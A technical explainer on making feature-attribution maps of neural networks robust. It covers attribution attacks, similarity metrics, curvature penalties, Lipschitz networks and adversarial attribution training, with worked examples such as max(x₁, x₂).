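# Training and certification for robust feature attributions

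## What robust attribution means and how it is measured

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Features can be the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application. The scores for one prediction form an attribution map. For images, software usually draws this map as a heatmap over the picture. A radiologist might use the heatmap to check whether a network responded to the lesion, and not to a label in the corner, when it flagged a scan as malignant.

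An attribution map is robust if small input changes that leave the prediction unchanged also leave the map roughly unchanged. Researchers have known since 2017 that maps for ordinary neural networks often lack this property. They have responded by changing the model or the attribution method so that maps change less, or by proving a bound on how much a given map can change. The problem remains open. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) still describes gradient-based maps as vulnerable to imperceptible manipulation, and the usual training remedies as too computationally demanding for large models. It also describes this vulnerability in maps made from attention weights, which set how strongly each part of a transformer network's input influences the others.

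### The gradient map and Integrated Gradients

Write f(x) for the model's score for the class it predicts, and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for an input with n features. The simplest attribution map is the gradient map, the list of partial derivatives:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

Each entry of the gradient map is the rate at which the output changes with that one feature. The map takes little computation, but it can mislead because it depends only on the immediate neighbourhood of x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map assigns zero attribution to the model's only feature.

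Their alternative, Integrated Gradients (IG), compares the input with a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, IG gives the feature a score of 1, the whole rise.

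The choice of baseline can change an attribution substantially. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). IG returns (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Both results are valid because each describes a different comparison. A test of whether a map is stable therefore has to hold the baseline fixed, or it will mix changes caused by the baseline with the changes it is meant to measure.

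### One output, two opposite maps

The instability appears even in the two-feature model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of its inputs. At (0.50, 0.49), the output is 0.50 and only x₁ affects it, so the gradient map is (1, 0). At (0.49, 0.50), the output is still 0.50, but only x₂ affects it, so the gradient map is (0, 1). The explanation reversed even though each feature changed by only 0.01 and the output stayed the same.

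IG from a zero baseline does no better here. The line from (0, 0) to (0.50, 0.49) stays on the side where x₁ is larger, so every gradient along it is (1, 0) and the IG map is (0.50, 0). The IG map for the other input is (0, 0.50).

Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Each map is correct at its own input, a point that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, make about real networks: the attribution method does what it should, and the fragility belongs to the network. Here the surface of f has a crease along x₁ = x₂, and the gradient jumps as the input crosses it. (Curvature, meaning how sharply a network's output surface bends, is the standard explanation for the effect.)

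Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, turned the idea into a definition. A map g is robust around x, with constant λ, if

‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x̃‖

for every x̃ within a chosen distance of x. Mathematicians call this a local Lipschitz condition. In the max example the inputs are 0.014 apart and the gradient maps 1.41 apart, so λ must be at least 100; for IG it must be at least 50. Start closer to the crease, at (0.500, 0.499), and the constant for the gradient map rises to 1,000. No finite λ covers every input. In their 2026 survey Sarpong and Commey report that raw gradient maps fail this condition in practice, and fail even the weaker requirement of continuity.

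Some methods give attributions that change smoothly across the crease. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to actual value. With a zero baseline, it gives (0.255, 0.245) before the move and (0.245, 0.255) after it. Calculating it exactly takes time exponential in the number of features, which is infeasible for images. Most work on robust attribution concerns gradients and IG.

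### The attribution attack

An attribution attack is a deliberate search for a move like the one above. In the form that Ghorbani and colleagues set out, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise D(g(x), g(x + δ))
subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and prediction(x + δ) = prediction(x)

The perturbation budget ε means little unless the norm is specified. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. In the max example, swapping the two inputs is a change of 0.01 in L∞ and 0.014 in L2, so the two norms are close. On a colour image with 150,000 values, changing every value by 0.01 is still a change of 0.01 in L∞ but about 3.9 in L2.

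D measures how much the map changed. An attacker who wants any disruption can define D as, for example, the loss of importance among the top-scored pixels. A targeted attacker picks a map in advance and minimises the distance to it.

Requiring only that the prediction stay unchanged is a loose condition. Two inputs can share a predicted class while the model's score for that class differs considerably, and a different map may then reflect a real difference in how the model responded. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to label-only tests for this reason. They count two inputs as similar only if both the inputs and the model's scores for the predicted class are close. Their objection applies to some published numbers, but the problem remains under their stricter condition. The max example meets it, since its output does not change at all. They also average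 the change in the map over the similar inputs, which is informative about ordinary noise but less useful against an attacker, who needs only one bad input.

### The demonstrations of 2017 and 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues posted the first systematic attacks in 2017 and published them in 2019. They used a small pre-trained network and 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. They attacked gradient maps, IG, and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had scored highest, and another shifted the heatmap's centre of mass. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the maps moved to regions a person would not pick out. IG was the hardest of the three to attack, but attacks on it still worked.

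As a baseline, they moved every pixel randomly up or down by 8 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with no optimisation. For all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Some of this change is real instability that occurs without an adversary, but some is probably due to the measure, because the same noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact.

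Those attacks mostly scrambled maps. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could choose the new map. They altered each image to bring its map close to a chosen target while keeping the network's whole output, not just its top label, nearly constant. They did this for each of six attribution methods on 100 randomly selected ImageNet images, using VGG-16, a standard image classifier at the time. Each target was the map of another image, so a photograph of a dog could be given the explanation for a cat. In one demonstration, the target was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Results were comparable on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller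 images.

The targeted result is more worrying because a coherent heatmap centred on the wrong object looks like an explanation, whereas a scrambled one may look odd to a reader. The samples were small, the networks are old, and both teams assumed an attacker with full access to the model. Still, the effect held across six quite different methods, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat it as well documented.

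### Comparing two maps

Researchers use several metrics to measure how much an attack changes an attribution map. The table shows an invented map over five features and two altered versions of it.

| Map | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Top-2 overlap | Kendall's τ | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | | | |
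| Altered A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Altered B | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that stay among the top k. The top two features are 1 and 2 in the original map and 4 and 2 in map A, so only feature 2 stays and the top-2 overlap is 50%. With k = 3, the overlap is 67%. The measure suits readers who look only at the brightest part of a heatmap, and it ignores features outside the top k.

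Rank correlation uses the whole ordering. The version most common in this literature is Kendall's tau, which Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, write for two maps a and b as

τ = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ sign(aᵢ − aⱼ) · sign(bᵢ − bⱼ)

with the sum running over all pairs i < j. Each pair adds 1 if both maps order it the same way and subtracts 1 if they disagree. Five features make ten pairs. Map A reverses four of them (1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4, 3 and 4) and keeps six, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means complete reversal. Some papers report Spearman's correlation instead, which correlates the ranks themselves; for map A it is 0.3.

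Cosine similarity treats the maps as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), so doubling every score in a map doesn't change the result. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each map's own mean. For map A, the cosine is 0.71 but the Pearson correlation is −0.03, which indicates almost no linear relation. The two differ because maps with only positive scores share a common component, which raises their cosine similarity but is removed when the means are subtracted. For the gradient maps of the max example, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and the Pearson correlation is −1. A robustness figure of 0.7 can therefore be good or mediocre depending on which measure a paper reports. Wang and Kong point out that on nearly flat maps, tiny differences can move the Pearson correlation anywhere between −1 and 1.

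The distance between two maps doesn't capture whether they rank features in the same order, which is what most users care about. Maps A and B both have a summed absolute difference of 0.70 from the original, but B keeps the original order while A scrambles it. Wang and Kong show the same thing with IG maps of a real image, where three altered maps at equal distance from the original had very different values of τ. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about how one map deforms into another, a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected τ. This is useful for training because cosine similarity gives an optimiser a slope to follow, unlike the sign function in τ.

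Comparing maps by rank order can also exaggerate a small difference. The Shapley maps of the max example, (0.255, 0.245) and (0.245, 0.255), are almost identical, but their τ is −1 because the two features swap ranks.

Similarity on one measure at one attack budget is weak evidence of robustness. Wang and colleagues attacked at four L∞ budgets, from 2 to 16 pixel levels, and measured top-k overlap, Spearman's correlation and cosine distance. They plotted each measure against budget and compared methods by the area under the curve. None of these measures assesses faithfulness, meaning whether the map reflects what the model uses. A method that returned the same map for every input would score perfectly on all of them.

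### Measured and certified robustness

Every figure so far comes from perturbations that somebody tried. They therefore depend on the attack, since they measure how far the worst map found with a given budget and search was from the original. A stronger search can make a figure worse but never better.

A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the map holds for every perturbation within a budget, including those nobody has thought of. The largest perturbation it covers is the certified radius. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) draws the line in these terms. Training penalties can improve robustness empirically but carry no guarantee, whereas its own certificates cover every L2 perturbation inside the radius. (Some certificates rest on random sampling and hold only with a stated statistical confidence.)

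A certified radius for the max example can be computed by hand. The crease lies at an L2 distance of 0.01/√2, or about 0.0071, from (0.50, 0.49). Any shorter perturbation leaves the gradient map at (1, 0), so this distance is a certified radius.

A tester who does not know the formula might try ten random perturbations of length 0.008. Only about 15% of directions reach the crease at that length, so there is a nearly 20% chance that all ten miss it. The tester would then report that the map survived every attack at 0.008, a larger figure than the certificate's, even though the map is not robust at 0.008. With thousands of features, directions that reach the crease become far rarer, and random testing becomes close to worthless.

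Real attackers follow gradients instead of guessing, but that search can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In a ReLU network, the gradient map is constant around almost every input, so its own derivative is zero and gives the search no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both avoided this problem by searching on a smoothed copy of the network and then checking the result on the original. Without the smoothed copy, they would have found no attack on the gradient map and might have mistaken that for robustness.

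## Penalising curvature during training

One response to attribution attacks is to train a network whose gradient changes slowly as the input changes. These methods add a term to the training loss or replace some of the network's components, without changing the attribution method. Most date from 2020 to 2022.

### A bound from second derivatives

The input Hessian H(x) is the n × n matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Row i gives the rate at which entry i of the gradient map changes as each feature changes. Let γ(t), for t from 0 to 1, be a path from x to x + δ. If f is twice differentiable, adding up the changes along the path gives

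∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

Multiplying a vector by H lengthens it by a factor of at most ‖H‖, so

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H* × (length of the path)

where H* is the largest value of ‖H‖ on the path. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived three defences from this inequality. They measured ‖H‖ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest lengthening factor. The path need not be the one the attacker's search followed. A straight line is the shortest choice, and its length is ‖δ‖.

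The bound does not apply to max(x₁, x₂), which has no second derivative on its crease. But max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and Softplus is a smooth substitute for ReLU:

Softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

Larger values of β bring the curve closer to ReLU. With β = 10, the gradient map is (0.525, 0.475) at (0.50, 0.49) and (0.475, 0.525) at (0.49, 0.50). The Hessian norm reaches its maximum of β/2 = 5 on the crease, and the two inputs are 0.0141 apart, so the map can change by at most 0.0707 between them. The actual change equals this bound to three significant figures. Without smoothing, the change was 1.41.

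The smoothing also changed the function, raising the output at both inputs from 0.50 to about 0.56. On the crease, the error is (ln 2)/β and the Hessian norm is β/2, so halving β halves the curvature but doubles the error. The two features still swap ranks, which the bound allows because it limits only the distance between the attribution maps.

A similar bound holds for IG. Suppose gradients along the paths from the baseline are no longer than G, Hessian norms there are no larger than H*, and no feature is further than M from its baseline value. Splitting the change in the IG map into a part due to the moved input and a part due to the changed gradients gives

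‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (G + M H*/2) × ‖δ‖

In the smoothed max example, the right-hand side is about 0.032 and the IG map moves by 0.025, compared with 0.71 before smoothing. Lower curvature should therefore stabilise IG as well, provided the curvature is low along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

H* is a maximum over a whole path, but a training penalty samples the Hessian only at the training images. A network can have a small Hessian at an image and a large one a short distance away, so a low penalty does not certify that the network's attributions are robust.

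### Three ways to reduce the Hessian

The most direct of the three defences adds the squared Hessian norm to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + ζ × Σ ‖H(x)‖²

The sum runs over the training images, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Software computes derivatives with a backward pass, which works from the network's output back to its input. Calculating H in full would take one backward pass for every input value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so it would need 3,072 passes.

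Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this with random vectors. Draw v with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of vⱼvₖ is then 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, so

E‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Hᵢⱼ Hᵢₖ E[vⱼvₖ] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = ‖H‖²

A program can compute Hv without forming H. One backward pass gives ∇f(x), and its dot product with v is a single number. A second backward pass differentiates that number with respect to the input, which gives Hv. This takes two backward passes instead of 3,072, but training must still differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights, as it does for any loss term.

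On the crease of the smoothed max example, ‖H‖² is 25 and the estimate from one draw is 12.5 × (v₁ − v₂)², so the draw (1, −1) gives 50 and the draw (1, 1) gives 0. The estimates vary this much because all the curvature lies in one direction. Dombrowski and colleagues found an error of only about 6% from one draw on their trained network, presumably because its curvature was spread over many directions. They judged one draw per image to be enough.

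Their second defence is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Its link to curvature is a bound for fully connected networks. Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices of the L layers, and let s₁ and s₂ be the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. Then

‖H‖ ≤ Σₘ (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² × ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) × s₁^(L+m−2) × s₂

with m running from 1 to L. There is one term for each layer because each layer's activation function adds some bending. For Softplus, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = β/4.

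With a single layer, the bound can be exact. The curved part of the smoothed max example is one Softplus unit with weights (1, −1), whose squared norm is 2, so the bound is 2 × 10/4 = 5, which equals the true maximum. With more layers, the bound becomes extremely loose. For six layers with a norm of 11 each, roughly the average in one of the trained CIFAR-10 networks, it is near 10¹³, while the measured Hessian norm of that network averaged 92. The formula gives a reason to expect that smaller weights reduce curvature, but it doesn't provide a useful limit on how far a map can move.

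ReLU networks need a different version, because s₂ grows without limit as Softplus approaches ReLU. For a path along which the output stays constant, Dombrowski and colleagues bound the squared change in the gradient map by the product of the squared layer norms, counted once for every crease the path crosses. In the max example, the path from (0.50, 0.49) through (0.50, 0.50) to (0.49, 0.50) keeps the output at 0.50 and crosses one crease. The weights (1, −1) have a squared norm of 2, and the squared change in the map is also 2. They conclude that weight decay certifiably improves robustness in ReLU networks. More precisely, weight decay lowers an upper bound on the change, but the actual change may be far below that bound and need not fall with it.

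The third defence is to train with Softplus in place of ReLU, which lowers s₂. Other work makes the swap only when computing the explanation. Training could in principle cancel the benefit, because a Softplus network with β = 1 can reproduce one with β = 10 exactly if its first-layer weights are ten times larger and its last-layer weights ten times smaller, with the biases adjusted to match. When the team trained networks from scratch at different values of β, weight norms stayed about the same and Hessian norms fell, so training did not cancel the benefit.

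### Results under random noise

Dombrowski and colleagues used a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they compared the map before and after adding Gaussian noise to the image. The table gives results for gradient maps at the highest of three noise levels, where the standard deviation was 2.5% of the pixel range, or about 6 out of 255.

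| Training | Natural accuracy | Pearson correlation of maps | Mean Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 | |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 | |
| Softplus (β = 10), weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| The same, with Hessian penalty ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |
| The same, with ζ = 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| The same, with ζ = 10⁻² | 82.7% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

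Combining all three measures at moderate strength raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps and from 0.53 to 0.82 for IG maps. The resulting network was also more accurate than the network with none of them.

Most of the gain in stability came from the Hessian penalty. A Softplus network with the same penalty and no weight decay also reached 0.73, but its accuracy was 85.7%, so weight decay mainly improved accuracy at that setting. A ReLU network trained with only weight decay, ten times stronger than in the table, reached 0.62 with 86.1% accuracy. Softplus had little effect at β = 10, but at β = 1, without weight decay or a penalty, it gave 0.61 with almost no loss of accuracy.

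Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network by its own rules, rose from 0.91 to 0.98. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients on the way back, rose from 0.78 to 0.94. But high stability is not always a good sign. Wang and colleagues excluded guided backpropagation from their own experiments because its maps may not be sensitive to the model.

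The noise was random, not chosen to damage the map, although the paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed". The test also favours the Hessian penalty. A small noise vector σv changes the gradient map by about σHv, and the expected squared size of that change is σ²‖H‖², so the penalty minimises, to a first approximation, the effect that the test measures. An attacker can change the map much more with a perturbation of the same length. If all the curvature at an input lay along one of the 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation in that direction would change the map about 55 times as much as typical noise would. The Frobenius norm limits the change in the worst direction as well as the average change, so the penalty should offer some protection against attacks, but these experiments did not measure it.

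Laplace noise gave nearly the same results, but Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully black or white.

### Smooth Surface Regularization

In the same year Wang and colleagues did test a curvature penalty against attacks. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), penalises only the direction of greatest curvature. For a symmetric matrix such as H, the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, ξ, gives the greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. Within a distance r of x, then,

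‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ r × |ξ|

This is a first-order approximation, since it uses the Hessian at x alone.

Because an ordinary ReLU network consists of linear pieces, the Hessian of a class score is zero almost everywhere, and a penalty on it would change nothing. SSR therefore uses the Hessian of the training loss. The loss curves even where the class scores are linear, because softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, is curved. Within a linear piece the Hessian of the loss is

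H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

Here p is the list of class probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, and the columns of W are the gradients of the class scores. The formula comes from earlier work by Singla and colleagues. It takes little computation because the non-zero eigenvalues of the matrix it gives are also those of a much smaller matrix. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the smaller matrix is 10 × 10 instead of 3,072 × 3,072.

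The formula omits the creases. It treats W as fixed, when the jump in W from one linear piece to the next is exactly what reverses the map in the max example. With two classes the omission is easy to see. The matrix then has a single non-zero eigenvalue,

p(1 − p) × ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

where w₁ and w₂ are the two gradients and p is the probability of the first class. Suppose the first class has the score max(x₁, x₂) and the second always scores 0. With x₁ = 0.50, the eigenvalue is about 0.235 whether x₂ is 0.01 or 0.4999. It does not depend on how close the input is to the crease.

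Training can therefore lower the SSR penalty by making the network flatter or its predictions more confident, without smoothing any creases. Flatter networks do have smaller jumps, since the jump between two gradients cannot exceed twice the length of the longer one. But this limits only the absolute size of the jumps and does not explain why features would keep their ranks, so the case for SSR has to rest on the experiments.

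The experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and 500 CIFAR-10 images. The team attacked at the four budgets already described and reported areas under the curve. The budgets span three doublings, so dividing an area by 3 gives an average. Under an attack on the top-scored pixels, the average share of the top 20 pixels that stayed in place was higher with SSR than with ordinary training, rising from 17% to 23% for gradient maps (here multiplied by the input) and from 28% to 35% for IG. Under the targeted attack of 2019, it rose from 16% to 27% for gradient maps and from 27% to 39% for IG. Spearman's correlation under the first attack rose from 0.62 to 0.74 for gradient maps and from 0.65 to 0.79 for IG.

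SSR helped on all of these measures, but most of the top 20 pixels still changed in every case. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause wrong predictions, gave comparable results without targeting attributions. It did worse than SSR on gradient maps under the first attack (14%) but better under the targeted attack (35% for gradient maps and 56% for IG).

The SSR results cover only CIFAR-10. The same paper's experiments on flower photographs tested averaging over noise on ordinarily trained networks, not SSR. It is also unclear how much SSR reduces natural accuracy, because Wang and colleagues reported accuracy on the training data. That accuracy was 81% at the penalty weight they chose and 62% at a weight three times as large.

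### When gradients only shrink

Software usually rescales a gradient map to the range from 0 to 255 before drawing it, so a reader sees only the relative sizes of the scores. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, argue that the Hessian penalty is therefore a poor objective.

Multiplying the weights and any biases of a network's last layer by 0.1 makes every class score, gradient and Hessian ten times smaller, along with the distance between the gradient maps of any two inputs. The predicted classes stay the same, and so do the heatmaps once software has rescaled them. In the original max example, without any smoothing, this reduces the change in the gradient map from 1.41 to 0.14, but the drawn map still moves entirely from one feature to the other.

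Shrinking the scores during training makes the network less confident and raises the ordinary loss, but it is still worthwhile if the penalty is heavy enough. Joo and colleagues show the effect in two-layer networks trained on points in a plane. In one network, which combined Softplus with a regulariser associated with small Hessian norms, the distance between the gradients at two neighbouring points fell, but their cosine similarity was very low, so the normalised maps remained very different.

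Shrinking gradients may also explain the last rows of the CIFAR-10 table, though this is a guess without gradient norms. Between ζ = 10⁻⁴ and ζ = 10⁻², the Hessian norm fell more than sevenfold and accuracy dropped by nearly four points, but the correlation between maps rose only from 0.88 to 0.90. This objection does not invalidate the earlier gains, because a uniform change of scale does not affect Pearson and Spearman correlations or top-k overlap.

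The remedy is to control the angle between neighbouring gradients. Write g for the gradient at x and Δ for its change. If Δ is shorter than g, the angle θ between g and g + Δ satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖Δ‖ / ‖g‖ ≤ H* × ‖δ‖ / ‖g‖

Multiplying the network's output by a constant scales H* and ‖g‖ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the smoothed max example, the right-hand side is 0.100, which corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees, almost exactly the true angle. Joo and colleagues similarly prove that the ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm bounds the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). A small Hessian therefore doesn't guarantee a small angle if the gradient has shrunk with it.

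Their training method adds two terms to the loss, the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance between neighbouring gradients. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the cosine term amounts to the Euclidean term applied to normalised gradients. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) also reports better robustness with cosine distance than with Euclidean distance, but its method aligns each gradient with the image itself rather than with neighbouring gradients.

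Joo and colleagues report that their method produced much more robust maps than recent competing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, without a significant loss of accuracy. They believed they were the first to test robust interpretation on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10, and said they could do so because their method needed little computation.

### Bounding the model instead of its gradient

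Another family of networks limits how fast the output can change. A model f is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. The gradient then has length at most L wherever it exists. The robustness condition for gradient maps has the same form but applies to ∇f, and a Lipschitz bound on f does not imply one on ∇f.

The function f(x) = |x| shows the difference. Its Lipschitz constant L is 1, and its derivative is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At x = 0.01, moving the input just past zero changes the derivative by 2 over a distance of about 0.01, so the robustness constant λ must be at least 200. At x = 0.001, λ must be at least 2,000.

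The first theorem of Wang and colleagues runs into this difficulty. It states that if a model is L-Lipschitz near x, its gradient map is robust there with a constant λ of order L. The proof arrives at

λ ≤ 2L / ‖x − x*‖

where x* is the nearby input at which the gradient has changed most relative to the distance moved. For |x| at x = 0.001 the right-hand side approaches 2/0.001 = 2,000, which is correct. The mistake is in the last step, which treats the distance in the denominator as a constant when it can be arbitrarily small.

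The claim fails even if f is smooth. The function √(x² + 0.001²) is smooth and 1-Lipschitz, but its second derivative at zero is 1,000. A Lipschitz bound of L does guarantee that the gradient map never changes by more than 2L, but this only limits the absolute size of the change, and rescaling the map removes that limit.

Engineers can nonetheless build 1-Lipschitz networks reliably, and these networks come with a certificate for the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial covering ten years of this work, explains the construction. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix lengthens a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the individual constants, so a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz. If the top class score of such a network exceeds the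 runner-up by m, no perturbation with an L2 norm below m/√2 can change the predicted class.

The certificate does not extend to the attribution map. A classifier with the two scores max(x₁, x₂) and 0 is 1-Lipschitz. At (0.50, 0.49) its margin is 0.50, which certifies the prediction out to a distance of 0.35, but a perturbation just larger than 0.0071 can change its gradient map from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

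Experiments have still found steadier maps in networks of this kind. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained theirs with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. They proved that for well-separated classes, the gradient of an ideal solution points along the line to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the size of the score equals the distance to that point. The gradient map then shows the shortest route to a different prediction.

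Even this ideal allows sudden reversals. If a class contains every input with both features below 1, the exact distance to its boundary is 1 − max(x₁, x₂). From (0.50, 0.49) the shortest way out is to raise x₁, and from (0.49, 0.50) it is to raise x₂, so the map reverses here too. The maximum has a kink where its two values are equal, and the networks in the experiments contain the same kink because their activation function, GroupSort2, sorts values in pairs by taking the maximum and minimum of each pair.

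Serrurier and colleagues measured stability without an attack, as Spearman's correlation between the maps of nearby inputs. The table gives their results for gradient maps; they report 1 minus the correlation.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.40 |

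IG maps also improved, by the same amount on ImageNet. The direction of the effect is consistent across four different datasets, but no correlation reaches 0.5. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 75% to 67%, or to 70% with twice as many parameters, and training took three to six times as long as for ordinary networks.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the Lipschitz constraint, because the ordinary networks also used a different loss (cross-entropy), a different activation function (ReLU) and batch normalisation, which the constrained ones lacked. Separating these effects would require changing one component at a time.

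The paper also reports that gradient maps of the constrained networks lie much closer to maps averaged over many noisy copies of the input, and concludes that these networks don't need such averaging. The distance was about nine times smaller than in ordinary networks on Fashion-MNIST and about 450 times smaller on CelebA, but only 14% smaller on ImageNet. The distance was Euclidean, so a network with smaller gradients would score better even if their directions were no steadier.

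## Training against worst-case attribution changes

A curvature penalty checks the network only at the training images. Another approach is to search the neighbourhood of each image for the perturbation that changes its attributions most, and to train on the result. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to do this, building on adversarial training, the standard defence against perturbations that cause wrong predictions. Most later methods keep the search but change the quantity it maximises.

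### The min-max objective

Let ℓ(x) be the training loss on an image x with its correct label, and let x̃ be any image within L∞ distance ε of x. Ordinary adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the worst-case loss, summed over the training images:

minimise Σ max ℓ(x̃)

Robust Attribution Regularization minimises a different sum:

minimise Σ [ ℓ(x) + λ × max s(IG(x, x̃)) ]

where

IGᵢ(x, x̃) = (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ(x + α(x̃ − x))/∂xᵢ dα

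Here, IG explains the loss instead of the usual class score, and its baseline is the original image instead of a black one. Entry i is the part of the rise in loss that comes from changing feature i. The size function s turns these entries into a single number, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Because there is a maximum inside the minimum, training alternates between two steps:

1. In the attack step, the weights stay fixed and the program searches for the worst x̃. It starts at a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the inner term, and clips any pixel that has left the budget. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it made 40 moves of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
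2. In the weight step, x̃ stays fixed. The program differentiates the whole objective with respect to the weights and updates them.

IG is computed from gradients, so both steps need second derivatives. The team approximated the integral with 50 points in the weight step but only 5 or 10 in the attack step, which they had to repeat many times per image.

They tested two choices of s. IG-NORM uses the sum of the attributions' absolute values, ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁. IG-SUM-NORM uses the plain sum of the attributions plus β times this norm, and sets λ = 1.

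### Sums and absolute values

Completeness, applied to the loss, gives

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x̃) = ℓ(x̃) − ℓ(x)

With the plain sum as s and λ = 1, the objective for one image becomes

ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x̃) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x̃)

This is ordinary adversarial training, which therefore already controls attributions to some extent. The same substitution turns IG-SUM-NORM into

max [ ℓ(x̃) + β‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ ]

or adversarial training with an attribution term added.

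The plain sum is a weak control because contributions can cancel. If a perturbation raises the loss by 3 through one pixel and lowers it by 3 through another, the plain sum is 0 but the sum of absolute values is 6. The sum of absolute values is never smaller than the plain sum, and a network can reduce it only by making individual contributions smaller.

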